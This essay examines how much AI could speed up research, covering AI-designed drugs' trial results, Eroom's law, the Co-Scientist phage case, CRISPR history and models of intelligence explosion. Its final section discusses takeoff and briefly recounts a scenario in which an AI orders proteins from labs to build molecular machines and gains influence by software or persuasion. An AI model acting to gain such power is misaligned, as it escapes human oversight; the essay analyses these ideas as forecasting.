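AI-designed drugs seem to do unusually well in phase 1. A 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis, cited by the drug discovery writer Pearlman in *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (2026), found that 80–90% of them passed, well above the historical rate. In phase 2, about 40% passed, much like other drugs. Because phase 2 tests whether a drug helps patients, Pearlman concludes that AI has improved the molecules without making it more likely that hitting the target will treat the disease.

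This may be right, but the phase 2 sample was small. If ten drugs had finished phase 2 and four had passed, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate would run from 12% to 74%. AI-designed drugs could be much better or much worse than others at this stage without the difference showing yet.

Rentosertib's own phase 2 results are promising but similarly limited. The trial divided 71 patients in China among a placebo and three doses, with about 18 in each group. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest once-daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, while the placebo group lost an average of 20.3. Existing IPF drugs only slow the decline, so a lasting gain would be an advance. But the trial mainly tested safety, and phase 3 will follow patients for 52 weeks.

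Other AI projects have already stopped. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. Verge Genomics had used AI to identify the drug's target. *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Fortune, 2025) reports that Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, shelved three drugs while cutting costs after a merger. Recursion called the decision "data-driven". A drug dropped to save money is weaker evidence against AI than one that fails a trial.

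In an August 2026 review in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, Andreas Bender and colleagues called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting medicines have moved beyond phase 2. Rentosertib took almost seven years to go from its target to phase 3. Many drugs from the same period would therefore still be in earlier trials even if they were going to succeed.

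### Time and money per approved drug

Bender and colleagues also calculated that a 20% improvement in the phase 2 failure rate would save more than the same improvement in any other factor, including the speed and cost of each stage.

A small model helps to explain this. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the chances that a drug passes each phase of trials. Let C₀ be the cost of all the work before human trials, and C₁, C₂ and C₃ the costs of the three phases. Then:

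cost per approved drug = (C₀ + C₁ + p₁C₂ + p₁p₂C₃) / (p₁p₂p₃)

The formula divides the average amount spent on a project, allowing for projects that stop early, by the chance that a project ends in approval. Replacing costs with durations gives project-years, the total time spent on successful and failed projects for each approved drug.

*AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a biotech investor's essay in The Century of Biology, draws on a 2024 report for the US health department that puts the cost of work before human trials at about $12 million and the cost of a phase 3 trial at about $90 million. The example below adds $8 million for phase 1 and $20 million for phase 2, so that work before trials is 30% of spending through phase 2, as in the essay. The assumed pass rates for the three phases are 50%, 30% and 70%, so about one drug in ten succeeds. The durations come from the Lilly model: five and a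 half years before trials, one and a half for phase 1, two and a half for phase 2, and four for phase 3 and review.

| What changes | Cost per approved drug | Project-years per approved drug | Time to approval for a successful drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $414 million | 84 | 13.5 years |
| Work before trials becomes 20% faster and cheaper | $391 million | 74 | 12.4 years |
| Phase 3 and review become 20% faster and cheaper | $389 million | 83 | 12.7 years |
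| Phase 1 failures fall by 20%, from 50% to 40% | $383 million | 73 | 13.5 years |
| Phase 2 failures fall by 20%, from 70% to 56% | $323 million | 59 | 13.5 years |
| Phase 3 failures fall by 20%, from 30% to 24% | $382 million | 78 | 13.5 years |

Reducing failures in phase 2 saves by far the most because most drugs that enter it fail. Removing a fifth of those failures raises the pass rate from 30% to 44%, while removing a fifth of phase 3 failures raises the phase 3 rate only from 70% to 76%. The ranking depends on what counts as an equal improvement. If each pass rate rose by a fifth instead, phase 3 would save the most, because nearly all the money has already been spent on a drug that fails there.

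With a fifth fewer phase 2 failures, companies could develop 28% more drugs with the same money, but none would arrive sooner. If AI instead halved the time and cost of all the work before trials, a successful drug would arrive sooner, in under 11 years. Each approval would take 58 project-years, about the same as with fewer phase 2 failures, but its cost would fall less, to $357 million.

The phase 1 results also carry more weight in the model than Pearlman gives them. If the phase 1 pass rate rose from 50% to 85% and the other rates stayed the same, 18% of drugs would succeed instead of 10.5%, and the cost per approval would fall to $336 million. This assumes that the extra drugs reaching phase 2 are as likely to work as the rest.

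### A long decline in drugs per dollar

Faster tools have disappointed drug developers before. In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips. Over six decades, halving at that rate raises the research spending per approved drug about a hundredfold.

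Over the same decades, researchers gained DNA sequencing, robotic screening and computer-aided design. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* notes that some measures of productivity have clearly improved since 2010, though the improvement is small compared with the earlier fall. It also finds that researchers have proposed many causes but have not worked out which matter most.

Scannell puts much of the blame on poor predictive models, the cells and animals in which companies test drugs before trying them in people. He tells Lubroth in *A conversation with Jack Scannell* that about 90% of projects fail in people, and that presumably nearly all of them had worked well in mice and cell cultures. Scannell now runs a biotech company and previously spent some years consulting on the quality of such models.

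A bad animal test can cancel out the benefit of faster drug design. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 candidates would work in people, and a mouse test passes 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It passes 4 good candidates and 19 bad ones, so 17% of the drugs that go on to trials would work. Designing ten times as many candidates would multiply both groups by ten, so the share would stay at 17%. If a better test passed only 5% of the bad candidates, the share would rise to 46%. An AI system trained on the mouse results would learn to predict what works in mice, so it would probably need human data to be much better at predicting what works in people.

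The Century of Biology, like Teslo, attributes the decline mainly to the rising cost of trials. George Yancopoulos, a co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, has said that a trial cost about $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000. The two explanations overlap, because a company with a model it could trust would run fewer trials that fail. But better prediction with AI would address Scannell's cause directly and do little about the price of treating each patient.

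### More candidates for the same trials

Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who describes himself as a believer in AI for biology, argued in October 2026 that cheap design will make the industry less productive for three to five years before things improve. In his argument, which Pearlman sets out in detail, AI models work best on familiar targets because they learn from existing drugs. Small teams can now design molecules that once required a large company, so many of them are likely to pursue the same targets. Booth counts more than 100 projects worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets.

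These projects will then compete for safety testing, manufacturing capacity and patients. Many of the drugs will be no better than existing treatments. Booth accepts that patients may benefit if the best drug emerges from a crowded field, but expects investors to earn less on average.

Booth's precedent is a 2001 report by the bank Lehman Brothers and the consultancy McKinsey, written when companies were rushing to use the newly sequenced human genome. Its title warned of "indigestion" in drug pipelines, as Osborne described at the time in the trade publication BioWorld. The report argued that this would happen because companies would chase new targets they did not yet understand. Booth expects the opposite mistake, too many drugs for well-understood targets, but the queue for trials would be much the same.

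Competition for trial patients could easily cancel the time saved by AI. If twice as many trials recruited from the same pool of patients, each would enrol at half the speed. The median enrolment period of 16.3 months would double, adding more than 16 months to a trial, compared with the 12 to 18 months Novartis saved on design. There are already signs of a queue. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of drugs in development has doubled while US approvals have stayed near 50 a year. Formation Bio sells faster drug development, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the approval figures come from the FDA.

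One reply is that AI can help choose better targets as well as design more molecules. Drugs whose targets have support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed, according to The Century of Biology. If better targets doubled the overall success rate, companies could get the same number of approvals from half as many projects, freeing trial sites and patients for other projects.

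Better targets could also shorten individual trials, because the number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect. If rentosertib had twice the effect assumed in its phase 3 trial, 80 patients instead of 320 might be enough to show it. Enrolment at the same sites would then take six and a half months. That would save over 19 months, which is more than the lower estimate of the time saved by faster design. Each patient would still take the drug for a year, though, and regulators might want more than 80 patients to check its safety.

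*Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*, an Owl Posting essay based partly on interviews with five people in and around the industry, argues that budgets, protocols and agreements with regulators largely fix a drug's path once trials begin. Excluding a group of patients then could cost $150,000 to $300,000 and delay a trial by three to six months, so executives avoid changes unless the case for them is overwhelming. Advice about targets, side effects and suitable patients is therefore most useful before the first trial, and its benefits take years to appear in the results.

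So far, the phase 2 results don't show that AI chooses better targets than people do. The crowding that Booth describes suggests that many companies aren't using AI to choose targets. Rentosertib is one of the first drugs with an AI-chosen target to reach phase 3, and its results are due in December 2029.

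## Arguments that better thinking needs fewer experiments

Historical breakdowns of research time can show the limits of what AI can do only if future projects need the same number and kind of experiments as past ones. Several writers argue that they won't, because a better thinker would learn more from each experiment, find quicker ones and skip those whose results it could predict. A breakdown of Novo Nordisk's old drug projects, for example, would have shown how long eight design-make-test cycles took, but not that the company would later need only three.

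### A few discoveries that drive a field

Dario Amodei's forecast for biology rests on the argument that better thinking needs fewer experiments. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new methods. He estimates that major discoveries, made about once a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Many are new ways to measure or alter living things, which help researchers get around the complexity of those things and the shortage of good data. Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

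The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to Amodei that skill matters more than long searches. But early success also brings a researcher money, equipment and good students, so repeated success is weak evidence of skill alone. Amodei also points out that successful projects were often small and looked unpromising at first. Small projects vastly outnumber large ones, though. If 1,000 small projects each had a 1% chance of a breakthrough and ten large ones each had a 30% chance, the small ones would produce about ten breakthroughs and the large ones about three, even though each large project was 30 times as likely to succeed.

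Amodei's case for faster progress depends more on two other claims, that many discoveries could have come years earlier and that most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. A tenfold increase in the rate of major discoveries would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, provided the rest of biology sped up as much. If major discoveries accounted for half of progress and the other half didn't speed up, the overall rate would rise only 5.5 times. Amodei expects the rest to speed up too because most other work builds on these discoveries.

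He is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year. Some discoveries depend on others, animal experiments take time, and new microscopes and laboratories must work before anyone can use them. Researchers also need some "irreducible" number of attempts to learn things they cannot deduce. Yet he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which averages at least 100 years per year.

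These views are compatible if latency is the main limit. If every major discovery takes three years of experiments and AI starts work on 1,000 discoveries on the same day, it will have made none of them after one year and all of them after three. Amodei also expects AI to reduce latency over time, for example by developing cell tests that replace animal experiments.

### CRISPR, from curiosity to tool

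Amodei's main example of a late discovery is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He writes that biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The dates are about right, but for most of that time nobody knew CRISPR was part of an immune system.

In 1987 a team at Osaka University reported a short piece of DNA that recurred at regular intervals in the gut bacterium E. coli, and said they did not know its function. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe in the early 1990s, and later in many other species. In 2003 he worked out what the repeats might be for by comparing the DNA between them, known as spacers, with public databases. Only 88 of about 4,500 spacers resembled any known sequence. About two thirds of those matched viruses or other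 DNA that invades microbes, which suggested that the spacers were records of past infections.

| Period | What happened | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 to 2003 | A few researchers found the repeats in more species, while databases of viral DNA grew | Partly unpursued, partly out of reach |
| 2003 to 2005 | Mojica matched spacers to viruses, and several journals rejected his paper | Brief thinking, then waiting |
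| 2005 to 2007 | Scientists at the food company Danisco showed that new spacers protect yogurt bacteria from viruses | Experiment |
| 2007 to 2012 | Researchers worked out how the system cuts DNA and directed it to chosen sequences in a test tube | Experiment |
| 2012 to early 2013 | Several teams edited genes in human cells | Experiment |

An AI that continually searched the databases could have matched some of the spacers without any new experiments, probably before 2003. It could not have done so in 1987, because biologists had sequenced very few of the viruses that infect bacteria. Even in 2003, 98% of the spacers matched nothing.

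Researchers saw the practical use of CRISPR fairly quickly once they understood how it worked. In 2008 two scientists at Northwestern University showed that it attacks DNA and noted that this might make it useful outside bacteria. But the version that became the standard tool needs a second RNA molecule, which Emmanuelle Charpentier's group reported only in 2011, after cataloguing the RNA in a disease-causing bacterium. She, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues published the programmable version the following year.

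Better thinking might therefore have saved several years before 2005 and some of the experiments after that. That would have been valuable, but it is much less than 25 years.

### Six ways to save time on experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, expect experiments to slow it down much less than most people assume. The online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why on a page titled *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*

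The page accepts the logic of Amdahl's law but argues that better thinking can also reduce the need for experiments. The table lists the six ways it suggests for doing this, with an example and a limit for each.

| Way to save time | Example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in old data | Matching CRISPR spacers to viruses | Someone must have collected the right data |
| Find a faster test that is just as reliable | Measuring bone density instead of waiting for fractures | Checking the fast test may take slow ones |
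| Run many quick, weak tests in parallel | Many cell tests instead of one animal study | Errors that all the tests share |
| Run many tests at once and untangle the results | Switching off different genes in thousands of cells in one dish | The cells need as long as ever to respond |
| Build devices that experiment faster | One bacterium that makes many different drugs | Developing the device takes experiments |
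| Build something that works whichever guess is right | A machine designed for each of the ten likeliest answers | Cost, and answers nobody thought of |

Many weak tests can replace a strong one only if they don't all go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a quick test of a drug is right 70% of the time. If 21 such tests make errors independently, the majority will be right 97% of the time. But suppose all 21 use mouse cells, and one drug in five affects mouse cells differently from human ones. The majority will then be wrong for about a fifth of drugs, however many mouse-cell tests the laboratory adds.

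Even with perfect reasoning, researchers need a minimum number of tests to choose among competing explanations. A yes-or-no test can at best halve the number of equally likely explanations, so choosing among 1,000 takes about ten tests. If existing knowledge rules out all but eight, three tests are enough. Researchers may still be able to run the ten tests in a single round if they can design them all in advance, but in biology they often can't.

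*If Anyone Builds It* compares software with space probes to argue that people already replace experiments with thought. Programmers release unfinished software and fix what breaks, because trying things is cheap. Space probe designers plan very carefully and fit as many experiments as they can on each probe, because a second launch would cost so much. The comparison is fair, but probe designers know the physics that governs their machines and can test the parts on the ground. Drug designers have no equally complete theory of the human body.

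### Einstein and the human genome

The supplement's main example of a theory that hardly needed a new experiment is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The supplement gives the wait for a test on new data as eight years. The test came in May 1919, when astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and measured how much the Sun's gravity bent their light. But Einstein had completed the theory in November 1915, so the wait was three and a half years. The eight years count from 1911, when he first calculated the effect and got half the correct value. Astronomers tried to check that figure during eclipses in 1912 and 1914, but bad weather and the outbreak of war prevented them.

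The corrected history supports the argument in one respect, because Einstein fixed his own prediction by thinking, before anyone had measured the effect. The finished theory also explained a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers since 1859. It predicted the discrepancy exactly, with no adjustable numbers, so there was good evidence for the theory well before the eclipse. But that evidence came from about 150 years of observing Mercury, and few theories in biology are precise enough for old data to confirm them in this way.

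The supplement is right that the wait for the eclipse held up little real progress, because no technology depended on general relativity at the time. It adds that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested the theory in less than a day using clocks on satellites, but nobody launched a satellite until 1957.

Engineers did test relativity when satellite navigation came to depend on it. A test satellite launched in 1977 carried an atomic clock with a correction for relativity that they could switch on. They ran the clock uncorrected for about 20 days, found that it gained time at a rate within 1% of the prediction, and then switched on the correction. The supplement incorrectly describes this arrangement as two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Preparing for both answers let the engineers launch without settling the question first, much as vaccine makers built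 factories before their trial results.

The supplement uses the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, as its example of intelligent people removing bottlenecks. The project was supposed to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers did most of the work in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. Finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is an acceleration factor of only 1.15, but this greatly understates how much the methods improved, because the original plan already assumed that sequencing would become far cheaper.

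The late burst also came largely from higher throughput. Sequencing centres ran large numbers of automated machines in parallel, partly because a private company, Celera, had joined the race in 1998. Machines can read fragments of DNA in any order, so adding machines shortened the project. The project left about 8% of the genome unread, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines could not then handle. Researchers had filled in nearly all of it by 2022, using machines that read much longer pieces.

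### Answers scattered across the literature

Sometimes all the facts needed for a discovery are already in print, but nobody has put them together. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found such a case in medicine. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers tighten, reported that patients had unusually thick blood and unusually sticky platelets. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood flow more easily and platelets less sticky. Researchers in the two fields rarely cited each other. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

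In 1989 a trial with 32 patients found that fish oil delayed attacks in the cold for people whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not for the others. The idea had come from reading alone, but a trial was needed to show which patients would benefit.

In 1988 Swanson found 11 indirect links of this kind between magnesium and migraine. Two trials published in 1996 gave conflicting results on whether magnesium prevents attacks. Nobody had pursued the idea in the years between the publication of the last paper Swanson needed and his reading of the literature. AI that reads whole literatures could shorten such gaps considerably.

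*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's system of AI agents that search the literature, propose hypotheses, criticise one another's and rank them in a tournament. In one test, Co-Scientist and Gary Peltz of Stanford University each chose existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Neither of Peltz's two choices helped in tests on human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's three did, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). Only a handful of papers had mentioned one of these drugs in connection with liver fibrosis, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system (2026).

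The result is encouraging but could easily be luck. If two of the five drugs worked, three picked at random would include both 30% of the time.

Co-Scientist also proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose five candidates for laboratory tests, and three reduced the growth or survival of cancer cells. When the researchers asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease, one of the three they tested worked. The best of the first five, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a phase 2 trial of patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease, which would require another trial.

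### Two days against ten years

The best-known test of Co-Scientist concerned a question that a team at Imperial College London had already answered but not published. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues study pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which carry genes for heads but not tails. O'Hare reports in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* that cf-PICIs occur in more than 200 bacterial species. They can also spread resistance to antibiotics. Before the team's work, nobody knew how they reached so many species when a tail normally attaches to only a few.

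Penadés's team, working with the structural biologist Tiago Costa, found that the heads leave the cell without tails and then join tails from different phages. To test Co-Scientist, they gave it their research question, the introduction to their paper and their reference list, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). Two days later it returned five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use tails from a variety of phages.

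Levey reports in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team had been thinking about the topic for over ten years. Penadés and Costa explain where much of that time went in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* Penadés was almost ready to publish his finding that these elements existed in about 2010, but a senior colleague warned him that other biologists would dismiss them as defective phages. He waited, and the team first described them in print in 2023.

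Meanwhile, the experiments puzzled the team because the elements copied themselves and filled their heads with DNA, but often failed to spread to other bacteria. Like everyone else in the field, the team assumed that particles leaving an infected cell already had tails, so it blamed the receiving bacteria and tried one strain after another. Then a student removed the dormant phages from an E. coli strain one at a time. Without one of them, the element still copied itself but no longer spread. Penadés realised that one phage might be activating the element while another supplied the tails. He says everything went very quickly after that because the remaining experiments were simple.

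Little of this time was spent thinking. Much of it went to experiments based on a wrong assumption, and some to delay in publishing. Better reasoning could still have shortened the experiments, because for years the team had held data that conflicted with its assumption.

Google DeepMind writes that the insight would have saved the team years. Costa suggests it would have saved only six months to a year, because perhaps 50% of the experiments would have failed instead of 90%. Each success takes ten attempts on average at a 90% failure rate and two at 50%, so the insight would have avoided four fifths of the attempts. If that would have saved six to twelve months, all the attempts together took about 8 to 15 months, a small part of the decade. Costa was speaking off the cuff, but if his figures are roughly right, much of the decade went on other work or on waiting.

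Most of the answer was also already in print when Co-Scientist started. Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues (2023), in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*, had reported that the elements make their own heads and take only tails from phages. The missing step was to recognize that the elements could take tails from phages other than their usual partner, including phages of other species.

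*Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He et al., 2025) traces this idea to an earlier finding that the elements are common in many different hosts. In the podcast, Penadés traces it to the student's experiment. Scientific papers usually present ideas in logical order, so they are poor evidence of how long the thinking took.

The hypothesis also did not explain how or when the heads and tails meet, and Penadés says the system answered poorly when the team asked. He thinks the problem was a lucky choice for the test because the necessary facts were already known and the experiments were easy.

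The team later asked Co-Scientist why plasmids, small loops of DNA that move between bacteria, rarely carry sequences that would let phages transport them. The answer was again unpublished. Most of its hypotheses seemed good but were wrong. Most papers treat plasmids as selfish, spreading as much as they can, but the team had concluded that spreading too much would harm the plasmids. Penadés thinks Co-Scientist succeeded with the tails because it did not share phage biologists' assumptions, but here it followed the assumption in most papers.

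Costa first asked the system how bacteria begin to pass DNA directly to one another, a question nobody had answered in 70 years. The system's leading hypothesis impressed him, but checking it would have taken many months, so the team switched to a question whose answer it knew. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report that some of the system's other ideas about cf-PICIs opened new lines of research in their laboratories. Better thinking can therefore reduce the number of experiments needed to answer one question while giving researchers reasons to run many others.

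### What existing data cannot supply

Amodei cites the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold as proof that AI can solve important problems much better than people can. But AlphaFold also depended on past experiments. Its developers trained the 2020 version on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that began in 1971 with seven. Researchers had determined most of the 170,000 by growing protein crystals and studying them with X-rays, which could take months or years for a difficult protein. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, replacing them all would cost about $17 billion.

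AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million structures, sparing researchers much laboratory work. It could make these predictions because researchers had spent five decades collecting data in a consistent form. *Who's working on it?*, an essay on AI-controlled experiments, describes such models as "piggybacking on data collected by human scientists".

Other fields may have to build their archives first. Biologists are cataloguing human cell types, for example, and by 2025 had nearly finished the first versions for 18 organs and systems. Failed experiments are harder to collect because researchers seldom publish them. Gottweis and colleagues list this as a limitation of Co-Scientist, along with its reliance on papers that are free to read.

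Some questions remain open even with all the existing data. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows why. For two competing explanations, A and B:

odds of A after the data = odds of A before × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

If both explanations predict the existing data equally well, the fraction is 1, and no amount of studying the data will favour either one. Better thinking can still help by finding an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results, or by showing that they never predicted the existing data equally well. The years of failed transfers in Penadés's laboratory fit the second case.

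In the leukaemia tests, one of the drugs Co-Scientist proposed, KIRA6, reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar in one type of cell and at 1,750 nanomolar in another. Nobody could have predicted that 175-fold difference with confidence from the literature, which contained no tests of the drug against leukaemia.

Noise also means more data is needed. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so halving it takes four times as many. Amodei, who has worked on measuring proteins, concedes that even huge biological datasets are noisy and leave out a lot, such as which kind of cell a protein came from. Laboratories can often run the extra measurements in parallel, so that noise adds more cost than time. In a clinical trial, though, each extra measurement may require another patient.

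### Insight as the slow part

*The Novelty Bottleneck* arrives at a speedup similar to Amodei's from nearly the opposite assumption. It supposes that about 90% of scientific labour is routine, such as running tests and analysing data, and that the other 10% is a chain of insights, each of which requires understanding the results of the one before. Many AI agents can divide the routine work among themselves, but the insights must come one at a time. By Amdahl's law, science could become at most ten times as fast, which would fit a century of progress into ten years.

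This limit applies only if the routine work takes no time at all. The paper describes a tenfold speedup of that work as plausible, which would make science as a whole 1/(0.1 + 0.9/10) = 5.3 times as fast. A century of progress would then take 19 years. The paper also says an AI might think 100 times as fast as a person, even if its insights still came one after another. Both speedups together would make science 1/(0.1/100 + 0.9/10) = 11 times as fast, and routine work would take up 99% of the remaining time. The laboratory would again be the slow part, and its physical delays are deliberately left out of the paper's model.

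The Imperial College case fits parts of both accounts. The team was stuck until it had the right insight, and the routine work went quickly after that. But the insight came from an experiment, so faster routine work might have led to it sooner. Co-Scientist later produced much the same idea by having many agents generate and compare hypotheses, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that adding agents doesn't speed up insight.

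If better thinking did avoid four fifths of experiments, as Costa's failure rates imply, ordinary research could be much faster. In the eight biomedical projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed, making the team's thinking instant would have made the work 2.0 times as fast, counting ethics approval and publication as waiting. If the experiments had also taken a fifth as long, the work would have been 3.6 times as fast, and approval and publication would have filled 80% of the remaining time.

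## What the breakdown implies for how fast AI could take off

Takeoff speed is how quickly the world moves from roughly human-level AI to AI that transforms technology and the economy. If most of the time spent on past discoveries went to experiments and waiting, it seems that even AI that thinks very fast would change the physical world slowly. In the eight biomedical projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed, for example, instant thinking would only have doubled the pace.

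This inference applies most directly to new physical technology, such as medicines and materials. It applies much less to AI itself, because AI researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to enrol. It also has little bearing on how fast people could build more of what already exists. A country that wanted a million more robots of a known design would need factories and metal, but no discoveries. An AI system that gained influence by writing software or persuading people would not need a laboratory.

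Even for physical technology, the survey doesn't rule out very fast progress. Dario Amodei's forecast for biology requires a tenfold speedup, which would cut the eight projects' total time from 579 months to 58. Experiments alone took 159 months, so even if thinking, ethics approval and publication became instant, the experiments would have to go about 2.7 times as fast. That would be a large change, but smaller than the fivefold reduction that Costa's failure rates implied for his team's work on phages.

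Slow experiments may also delay progress more than they limit its eventual rate. In the Eli Lilly model, trials and review take eight years. Suppose AI suddenly supplied ten times the usual number of good drug candidates, and companies could find enough patients to test them. None of these would be approved for eight years, and then approvals would rise to ten times the usual number. Someone who counted approvals after five years might conclude that AI had no effect.

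### Yudkowsky's early treatment of speed

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes time as "serial causal depth", the number of events that can happen one after another. A processor of that period could perform about 10^14 operations in sequence in a day. People making one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years would have made only about 10^12 remarks. An AI could therefore fit a very long chain of reasoning into a day, unless it had to wait for something in the outside world.

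How often that happens depends on the field. Yudkowsky thought astronomers who could think twice as fast would still be held up by limited telescope time, while thinking speed was almost the only limit in pure mathematics. He believed thinking was the main limit in most other fields too, because most laboratories close overnight. If instruments were the bottleneck, he reasoned, laboratories would run them around the clock, as particle physicists do.

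The evidence from biology weakens that inference, because a cell culture keeps growing after everyone has gone home. An empty laboratory suggests that the equipment isn't scarce, but the project may still be waiting for a biological process to finish, a delivery to arrive or someone to start the next step in the morning.

Yudkowsky accepted that slow physical work might hold back an AI's growth, and compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor produced 1.0006 new ones on average, so the reaction grew. But 0.6% of the new neutrons emerged late, and the reaction could not grow without them, so it took two minutes to double. If each neutron had produced an average of 1.0006 new ones immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time needed to build new instruments and robots could slow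 an AI's growth in the same way.

Yudkowsky expected this delay to be short. In his scenario, an AI learns to predict protein structures and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It soon uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machines. AlphaFold has since predicted huge numbers of protein structures, and no such machines have followed. This is some evidence against the scenario, but AlphaFold cannot plan research, and Yudkowsky had a far more capable system in mind. AlphaFold also depended on decades of laboratory data, not on thought alone.

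### Why AI research is different

An experiment in AI research is a computation. Researchers change a training method, train a model with it and measure how well the model performs, but they still have to wait for training runs. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the time to train a new leading model at about three months. Researchers also wait for chips, because many experiments compete for the same computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10%.

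Better software can shorten these waits, but not a 52-week animal study. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computation, the next run can take half as long. But if a company uses the method to train a more capable model instead, the run may take three months again.

If AI systems did this research, each improvement would increase the research going into the next one. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether progress could then keep accelerating without new chips. The answer depends on a number they call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done to date doubles.

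Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its efficiency doubles the research it does per month on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, because the easiest improvements have gone. So:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that r stays constant.

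| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | About 510 years |
| 1 | Takes as long | 5 years |
| 1.07 | Takes 4% less time | 4.1 years |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | 1 year and 8 months |

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In reality r must eventually fall, because there is some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do.

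Eth and Davidson quote estimates of r for several kinds of software, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. After allowing for improvements that measures of efficiency miss, they guess that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. Because researchers made these gains while their supply of computing power was growing rapidly, Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed supply. The table gives five centuries for the low end of that range and 20 months for the high end.

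### The dispute over scarce computing power

Much of this uncertainty is about whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, AI researchers can keep making progress on a fixed set of chips by thinking harder about each experiment. If it is below 1, extra thinking eventually adds almost nothing. Jones's model combines tasks with a harmonic mean, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. In that model, perfecting one of two equal tasks can at most double output.

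In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing from the choices of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. When researchers' pay rises relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace researchers with computing should buy more computing per researcher. They estimated the elasticity at 2.58, which means that a 10% rise in relative pay goes with about 28% more computing per employee. If that is right, scarce chips alone would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

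They then changed one assumption, counting how many experiments a company could afford at the scale of its leading model instead of its raw computing power. Leading models had grown so quickly that each such experiment had become more expensive, even though computing had become much cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

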